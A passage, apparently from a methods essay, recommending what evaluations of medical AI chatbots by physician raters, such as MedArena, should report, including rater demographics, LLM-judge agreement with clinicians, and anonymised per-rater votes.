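- the ranking before and after weighting, with intervals that allow for repeated votes by the same person
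- for any LLM judge, its exact version and prompt, and its agreement with clinicians on each criterion and each model's answers

Feng and colleagues report invitations, completion and votes per rater well, but their summary of the raters omits ages and years in practice, and they don't state how much the physicians earned. MedArena's developers report experience and specialties in detail, but not the split between US and foreign voters.

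The most useful addition would be each rater's individual votes, with an anonymous code and a few of the rater's traits. A hospital could then reweight the panel to resemble its own staff, and other researchers could fit a model with terms for groups of raters. Organisers would need to keep the traits broad, because in a panel of 149 physicians from 36 states, a specialty and a state might be enough to identify someone.
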